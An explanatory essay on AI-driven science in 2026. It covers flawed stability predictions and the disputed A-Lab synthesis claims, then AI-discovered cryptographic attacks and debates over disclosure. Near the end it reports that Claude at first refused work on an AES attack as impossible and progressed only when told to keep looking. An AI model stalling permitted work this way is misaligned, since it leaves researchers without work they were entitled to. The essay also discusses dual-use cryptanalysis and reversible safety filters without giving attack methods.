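The A-Lab ran into an error in density functional theory (DFT) calculations when it tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ and kept getting LaMnO₃. Chemists have often made LaMnO₃, but DFT places it 0.12 eV per atom above the hull. With a more realistic energy for LaMnO₃, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would no longer look stable.

### What the energy leaves out

The calculation describes a crystal at absolute zero in which every atomic position holds a particular element. In a real crystal, two similar elements may share a set of positions at random. Heat favours this disorder because there are many more ways to mix the atoms than to keep them apart. If two elements share some positions equally, ideal mixing lowers the free energy, which decides stability at a given temperature, by

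kT × ln 2

for each shared position, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C this is about 0.076 eV. If a quarter of the atoms are in such positions, the advantage is about 0.019 eV per atom, almost as large as the margin that made the candidate at −0.52 look stable. A furnace can therefore produce a disordered compound even when the calculation favours an ordered one.

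A low energy also does not mean that anyone can make the compound. Only 30% of the A-Lab's 353 recipes produced their targets. It failed to make 17 targets. Eleven of these involved reactions that were too slow, and another formed a glass instead of a crystal. The hull test does not show whether a compound would be useful, either.

### Ten crystals chosen at random

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) reported "scant evidence" of GNoME compounds that were novel, credible and useful. They examined the first 250 of 2,047 entries in a public showcase and 10 entries picked at random from the full list of 384,870.

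They matched all ten random entries to structures in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a standard catalogue of known crystals. One entry, Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, gives hafnium and zirconium separate positions, although the two are among the most similar elements in the periodic table. If hafnium, zirconium and niobium share positions instead, the structure is that of a known compound of zirconium, iridium and nitrogen.

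Ten entries are a small sample. If a quarter of GNoME's list had no known counterpart, a random ten would still include none of those about 6% of the time. But Cheetham and Seshadri also compared the symmetry of all 384,870 crystals with that of known ones. The four most common symmetry types on GNoME's list account for about a third of it, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common types among known crystals lacks such a centre, and it accounts for 1% of structures. Giving similar atoms separate positions lowers a crystal's symmetry, so one would expect this pattern if GNoME had listed many disordered compounds as ordered ones.

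Other entries are impractical or implausible. More than 41,000, or 11% of the list, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium, promethium and plutonium. Actinium is also scarce, with less than a milligram in a ton of uranium. TbSmF₃₀ has so much fluorine that its predicted structure includes loose fluorine molecules. Cheetham and Seshadri suspect that such entries come from the difficulty of handling gases in energy calculations. A search for low energies will tend to collect such errors, as a search against any proxy does.

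They object that nobody has shown the listed compounds to be useful. The few examples in the *Nature* paper are possible battery materials that conduct lithium ions, but they contain elements that tend to make such materials break down in use.

Cheetham and Seshadri's case against novelty is less complete. They describe finding new compositions within known structure types as an important goal, so a match with a known structure doesn't show that a compound is known. Their objection about disorder is more serious, because a disordered version of a predicted compound may already exist or may be a minor variation on something that does. They found the overall compositions credible and the underlying approach sound, so The Stack went too far in taking their critique as a hint that GNoME had in effect hallucinated many of its materials.

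Google DeepMind's team did not withdraw the claim, and it expanded the dataset in August 2024. In slides from that October, GNoME co-author Aykol (2024) advertised more than 400,000 new stable materials. Aykol also cited 736 structures that experimenters had already made, and later work in which GNoME guided the synthesis of new chlorides. The 736 structures show that some of the predictions were right, but they are only 0.2% of the list, and nobody can calculate a success rate from them without a count of failed attempts.

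### How the A-Lab identified its products

The A-Lab's results need separate scrutiny. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that Cheetham and Seshadri's critique concerns GNoME's list of predicted materials, not the A-Lab's experiments.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The team took the targets from the Materials Project and checked them against Google DeepMind's data. Each target lay on the hull or within 0.01 eV per atom of it. Language models trained on published recipes suggested ingredients, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and put the products in an X-ray machine.

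A crystalline powder scatters X-rays most strongly at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, and chemists use the resulting pattern of peaks to identify compounds. The A-Lab gave each pattern to a neural network trained on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds that share its elements. A second program then did a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. If the target appeared to make up more than half of the sample, the A-Lab stopped looking for a better recipe.

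The fit is also a proxy, because different crystals can produce nearly the same diffraction pattern. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that a chemist who claims a new compound should first try to explain the pattern with known compounds. They reviewed the 36 products classed as full successes, including two that people had helped to make, and found errors in the analysis of 35.

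| Error | Products affected |
|---|---|
| The model fits the pattern too poorly to support a conclusion | 18 |
| The fitted structure is not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted order, and a disordered version is known | 24 |
| The identification is correct, but the compound was already known | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄ is a clear example of missing order. The prediction gave magnesium and nickel separate positions, which would produce an extra peak at about 21°. The measured pattern has no such peak. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, on the other hand, mix in any proportion, and the spacing of the atoms changes steadily with the mixture. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, while the A-Lab's product measured 4.203. The share of nickel should therefore be about

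(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) = 26%,

close to the 25% that the robots had put in. Leeman and colleagues conclude that the A-Lab had made an ordinary mixed oxide that chemists have studied for years.

Five other products were lead antimony oxides with some of the antimony replaced by another element. Leeman and colleagues identify them as disordered compounds, related to the pigment Naples Yellow, that other chemists had reported in the 1980s. The ancient Egyptians used a version that contains tin. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so its X-ray pattern could hardly have shown whether the two elements were ordered.

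Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their check required expertise but no laboratory, because they reconstructed the measurements from the published graphs and analysed them with the same refinement software as the A-Lab. Their preprint appeared on 8 January 2024, less than six weeks after the *Nature* paper. They concede that the reconstructed data were worse than the originals and that others might improve on their fits.

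### The correction

*Nature* published a correction in 2026, more than two years after the original paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues write that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also removed one compound mistakenly included in the training data, which left 40 reported successes out of 57. After reanalysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 and classed the other four as inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this reanalysis.

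The corrected A-Lab paper is titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, with "inorganic materials" replacing "novel materials". It acknowledges that the same or closely related compositions had already been reported for many of the targets. It also states that a partially disordered version of a target counts as a success.

Szymanski and colleagues counted 36 successes and their critics counted no new materials, but both counts can be right because the two sides used different criteria. For Mg₃NiO₄, for example, both sides describe a disordered product, but only Szymanski and colleagues count it as the target. Their rule is reasonable for testing whether a robot can find a working recipe, but poor for supporting a claim of discovery, since the disordered version may have been known for decades. The critics were therefore right about novelty, as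 Szymanski and colleagues largely concede in their correction.

The two sides still disagree about the poor fits. Szymanski and colleagues had the original measurements, and report that in all 36 cases they could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. But they were checking their own work, and patterns from impure samples are hard to interpret. Many learned societies also expect a chemical analysis of any newly reported material. For a mixture, this analysis gives only an average, so the A-Lab's 50% threshold would have made it much less useful.

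The correction also makes the hull test look less informative. Szymanski and colleagues found no clear link between a target's computed stability and whether the A-Lab made it. But they had chosen only targets on or very near the hull, so their result doesn't show that computed stability is useless for rejecting bad candidates.

### Thirty-four predictions in a furnace

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tested the hull more directly. They chose 34 three-element compounds, almost all on or very near a hull, from the Materials Project and two similar databases, and tried to make them by melting the elements together with an electric arc.

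| Outcome | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Formed in the predicted structure or a close alternative, not reported before | 5 |
| Formed in the predicted structure or a close alternative, already reported | 3 |
| Formed a disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Formed another disordered mixture | 1 |
| Separated into several compounds | 11 |
| Did not form the predicted structure, products unidentified | 4 |

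Only three of the 34, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, met the strictest standard, which required an ordered compound that matched the prediction and had a composition nobody had reported. In the terms of the false-acceptance formula, about 9% of what the databases accepted was correct. This figure doesn't apply to GNoME's list, which Di Gianluca and colleagues did not test, or to oxides like those the A-Lab made. Some of the failures might form by another method.

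Of the 31 compounds listed in more than one database, 14 are below the hull in one and above it in another. For two titanium compounds, the databases' computed margins differ by about 0.1 eV per atom, five times the margin of the imaginary A₃B.

The databases also did not reliably show whether a compound was new. The Materials Project labels YSnCu "theoretical", although the compound is in the ICSD. Di Gianluca and colleagues recognised the three known compounds only after a more thorough search of the literature. That search requires no lab work, so it would have been an easy check to run first.

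Making the samples was fairly quick, since each needed three to five melts of up to 30 seconds. Some then spent a week at 1,000 °C, but this did not always produce the predicted order. Diffraction couldn't always show whether a sample had this order. For two compounds containing iron and cobalt, the peaks that would reveal it are at most 0.04% as strong as the main peak. Di Gianluca and colleagues class both as disordered but say that either could be the predicted compound.

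### Better filters and better fits

The same experiment suggests an easy way to improve the hull test. Di Gianluca and colleagues applied three filters. Each compound had to lie below the hull in one particular database. A model that uses only the chemical formula had to put the chance of disorder below 20%. A simulation had to show that the atoms would return to their places after a small push. Eight of the 11 compounds that passed all three filters formed, and none of the other 23 did.

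These figures probably overstate how well the filters work, because Di Gianluca and colleagues chose the filters after seeing which compounds formed. The disorder model also learned from compounds that people had already made, so it may do worse on unfamiliar chemistry. The filters don't test novelty, since three of the eight were the compounds that other chemists had already reported.

A larger energy margin should also help. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a study by Gautier and colleagues in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed in the expected structure. The six purest products lay at least 0.13 eV per atom below the hull, about five times the typical margin of the eight compounds that formed in the newer experiment. At that margin, an error of a few hundredths of an electronvolt is too small to reverse a prediction of stability. But Gautier and colleagues also worked only in one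 well-understood chemical family, so the margin may not fully explain their success.

Comparing rival explanations can improve automated diffraction analysis. *Dara* (2025) presents a program that keeps several hypotheses about which compounds are in a powder. Software by Di Gianluca and colleagues handles disorder more thoroughly by adding a fully disordered version of every ordered structure to its list of candidates. It then ranks combinations by their fit to the pattern, their energy and their agreement with the ingredients. Claude ran some of the refinements, but people made the final choice for every sample.

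Other groups have repeated the original mistake. Microsoft presented the compound TaCr₂O₆ as a proof of concept for MatterGen, its model for generating crystals. Juelsholt (2025) notes in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* that the synthesised compound was disordered. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, chemists had already made this disordered form in 1971.

### Making a candidate in order to check it

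A laboratory test weakens confinement, because the candidate has to exist before anyone can measure it. The A-Lab's team therefore restricted what the robots could attempt, excluding radioactive elements, mercury, arsenic and any compound that calculations predicted would react with air. They did not exclude lead, which several of the products contained. A list of forbidden elements is a crude safeguard, since harmless elements can form harmful compounds, and the prediction about air depends on the same kind of energy calculation as the hull. The restrictions were probably adequate for a few grams of oxide and phosphate powder, where people had chosen the targets from a public database and could inspect each one beforehand.

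## AI cryptanalysis: results that are dangerous because they are correct

The A-Lab's team had to guard against making something harmful by accident, but in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break encryption, every successful search finds something that could do harm. AI models made several such discoveries in 2026, and by December the US National Security Agency (NSA) was warning about unpublished results.

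### Why a correct attack passes every check

Multiplying two primes is enough to check whether they are the factors of RSA-250, a challenge number that protects nothing. The same check would confirm the factors of a bank's RSA key, and a thief could use those factors to impersonate the bank. Both results would be correct. Whether they are dangerous depends on who relies on the number, which can't be determined from the factors alone.

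An engineer can add a missing property to the specification of a program like lean-zip. But if a request for a practical attack on a working cipher also required that the result "cannot harm anyone", no attack could satisfy it.

A sound verifier makes matters worse, because every attack it accepts works. When correct candidates are very rare, an imperfect evaluator may accept about 100 wrong ones for each correct one, as in the earlier example, so a thief would have to sort through the accepted attacks to find one that works. Confinement doesn't help either, because it lets accepted candidates out, and here those are the dangerous ones.

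Drug designers had faced a version of this problem a few years earlier. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina and colleagues (2022) described a generator whose score normally penalised molecules that a model predicted to be toxic. When they reversed that penalty, it proposed thousands of likely poisons within hours. The researchers made none of them. The score only predicted toxicity, so some of these molecules may have been harmless, whereas a test of an attack on a cipher can be nearly exact.

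### The attacks that Anthropic published in July

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had developed with a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which show that a message came from the holder of a secret key. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Mythos needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find, develop and check an attack that halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack was still impractical against larger versions, and nobody was using HAWK yet.

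The other attack is on a form of AES weakened from 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. AES is the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but it is still impossible in practice because it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice.

In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, compares how hard the HAWK and AES attacks are to check. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK that its designers provided as a challenge, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. Nobody can run the AES attack, and although Mythos developed it in about a week, two Anthropic researchers who were not experts in cryptography took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Green thinks Lean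 proofs could help with such results, although experts would often still have to check the wording of the theorem.

A test that runs the attack is also very hard to pass by luck. The tester picks a random key, hides it from the attack program and checks whether the program recovers it. With a 128-bit key, a blind guess succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts.

The attacks that could do the most damage are also the easiest to verify, because any attack that takes little enough computation to use can also be tested. A spy who stole one could use it without understanding it or trusting the model that found it.

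### The lattice results of November

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice-based cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Two US standards, ML-KEM for setting up secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are lattice-based. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found a faster way to solve some of the underlying problems, but only at sizes far beyond practical use. The company said the finding lowered its long-term confidence in the two standards. It also tested whether the method could threaten widely used systems and concluded that "it could not", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*.

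The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers, reached a similar conclusion. It estimated that breaking today's encryption this way would take at least 10³⁰¹ quantum operations. At a billion billion operations per second, that would take more than 10²⁷⁵ years.

A method that is faster in theory can still be useless if its advantage appears only on very large problems. IT之家's *松口气* (2026) describes a new attack that may run in quasi-polynomial time under certain conditions, which means that the number of steps grows more slowly than an exponential. Suppose, with invented formulas, that an older method takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size n and a newer one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)³. The newer method would then take more steps than the older one for every n from 3 to about 980.

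| Size n | Older method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2⁵¹² steps |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ steps | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2¹⁷²⁸ steps |

The newer method outperforms the older one only above a size of about 1,000, where nobody could finish either calculation. But an improved version might do so at smaller sizes, and the review group expects researchers to improve Anthropic's attack soon, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*.

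Some of the results were reassuring. Anthropic found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, and its other three papers strengthened confidence in a slower alternative to the two standards.

### Confirmed warnings and unconfirmed rumours

On 2 December, the NSA said leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use, according to the Associated Press report *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, carried by WPXI. The agency called this a significant threat. In a second statement, the NSA and two other US bodies said recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

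The two statements are compatible. The second would still be true if the threat were immediate but narrow, or widespread but some years away.

The NSA did not say what the discoveries were. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that a US official told *The Wall Street Journal* the discoveries were different from the one Anthropic had just published, but declined to name the companies involved. AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *Math* says *The Washington Post* also reported that the warnings concern an unpublished AI breakthrough, but the feed labels the item a rumour. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, however, confirmed on the record that he was briefed on something he cannot yet describe. "Yes, it's a big deal", he wrote in a post that appears in The Straits Times' *Do not ignore this*.

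There is much less support for the rumour that an AI company can factor large numbers quickly, which would break RSA. The rumour spread after Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, mentioned it on his blog on 24 November. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that he had only heard this rumour, but was virtually certain, from several sources he trusted, that AI companies had results that would break some of today's cryptography. He didn't know which results, and added that this was far from a fast factoring method. On 27 November he wrote that he had specific information about a forthcoming theoretical advance that would not endanger deployed systems. Anthropic's papers appeared three days later and fit that description.

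Nobody has publicly demonstrated a practical attack on RSA at the key sizes in use. The record factorisation is of RSA-260, which has 260 digits, while RSA keys today usually have more than 600.

### Who decided what to disclose

Anthropic itself decided how to disclose its results. It told HAWK's designers in June and coordinated publication in July with a notice on a public mailing list of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the standards process. It also gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after publication, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

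The company privately told several cryptographers about the lattice results on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Some of them belonged to the review group, which discussed the results at an invitation-only meeting at MIT, according to AIAIAI.FYI, citing *The Information*.

The group calls itself independent, and its members serve in a personal capacity. It offers advice on how to disclose a weakness and whom to tell. But according to The Free Press Journal's *Not An Anthropic Group*, the group's website did not explain how it would choose cases or publish findings, or whether it had any formal authority. A company that finds a serious weakness apparently does not have to ask for the group's advice or follow it.

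The public doesn't know who made which decisions about the discoveries behind the NSA's warning. In July, Anthropic urged researchers to consider what to do if a model found a weakness with immediate consequences, and said the answer would need input from academia, government and industry. Four months later, governments and companies were handling undisclosed weaknesses without any publicly agreed procedure.

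### Choosing problems and judging harm

The safest time to intervene is before the search starts, when the targets are chosen. Many of the targets in Anthropic's July report were weakened ciphers, including AES with 7 of its 10 rounds, LEA with 13 of its 24 and Serpent with 6 of its 32. Cryptographers have long worked this way, because an attack on a weakened cipher shows how much safety margin remains without exposing anyone's data.

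But defenders also need to know about weaknesses in the full systems. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of the review group, argues that using AI to look for them "is a must" because adversaries may otherwise find them first (The Block, *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks*, 2026). Dangerous questions can also look harmless. A faster way to factor numbers is a respectable goal in pure mathematics, and nobody can know beforehand whether the answer will be practical. Google published a new factoring algorithm in November that Aaronson considered important in theory but useless for breaking encryption.

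A second evaluator could estimate the harm that a correct result might do before anyone releases it. It would be a proxy, because harm depends on who uses a cipher, how quickly they can replace it and what computers an attacker has. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* that verifying the mathematics does not settle these questions. The review group's count of operations is an unusually good proxy, because an error of a hundred digits would not change the conclusion, but it applies only to the attack in its present form.

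Automating this judgement would create another risk. Urbina and colleagues used a toxicity score as a safety filter, then reversed it to search for poisons. A program that ranks mathematical results by how much encryption they endanger would be just as useful to someone who wanted to break that encryption.

### Secrecy, and results that outsiders cannot check

Attackers can use a method of breaking encryption as soon as it is public, while defenders may need years to replace the encryption. When an AI scan found a bug in Bitcoin's main software in October, the developers released a fix before disclosing the bug. That order works well for a program that users can update in days. But officials in the US and elsewhere hope to finish moving to quantum-resistant encryption by 2031, and keeping an attack secret for that long would be very difficult.

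Even keeping an attack completely secret would not protect everything. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If a medical record sent in 2030 under the old encryption should stay private for 20 years, any attack that becomes practical before 2050 puts it at risk. This is a good reason to warn people early, even without giving details. The review group also recommends combining methods that rest on different mathematics and building systems whose algorithms are easy to replace.

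Even if AI companies keep code-breaking algorithms secret, thieves might steal them, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes. Others may also find the same results independently. The searches that Anthropic described cost about $100,000 per attack, which many governments and companies could afford. If a company withholds a paper but later releases the model that produced it, others may be able to reproduce the result soon afterward.

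Researchers object that secrecy prevents them from judging the evidence. Chris Peikert, a lattice specialist in the review group, wants AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. He says uncertainty about what models can do "does real damage" to decisions about which schemes to trust. Some experts told CNN that the lack of information before Anthropic's announcement had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms.

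A simple calculation supports Peikert's request. Suppose that cryptographers give a scheme a 10% chance of having a serious weakness, and that a model would find such a weakness 80% of the time. If the company reports a failed search, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%.

But a company that always reports its failures cannot easily hide a success, because its silence would suggest it has found something. Companies could avoid this by publishing every report after the same fixed delay, though a delay of months would be too short for a weakness that takes years to fix.

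Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne complained that Anthropic had "little reason" to keep its lattice result secret for so long, since it posed no immediate danger. But the danger was harder to judge before experts had finished checking the result. The two weeks between private disclosure and publication seem reasonable, given that the AES attack took nearly a month to check. The objection is stronger when secrecy protects nobody, as with the delayed release of the Yang–Mills proof.

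Withholding details may also achieve little if similar work is already public. By early April, Google had published an estimate of what a quantum computer would need to break a common signature method. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), a thread on the mailing list for the NIST standards, Marcel Tiepelt replied that he didn't find the numbers very surprising because a 2025 paper on RSA had already given figures of the same magnitude, along with the details behind them.

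A company can sometimes prove that it has an attack without revealing how the attack works. Outsiders could generate new keys and ask the company to recover them, much as Eric Lu could show that he had factored RSA-260 by publishing its two factors. If the attack takes too much computation to run, the company might instead use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing why. Several members of the review group specialise in this technique. The company would still have to state what it was proving, and that statement might help an attacker.

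Even without details, news that an attack exists can help others find it. When Anthropic first set Claude to work on AES, Claude refused because it considered an improvement impossible, and it made progress only after a researcher told it to keep looking. A credible announcement that a cipher has a weakness could give other people and models the same encouragement.
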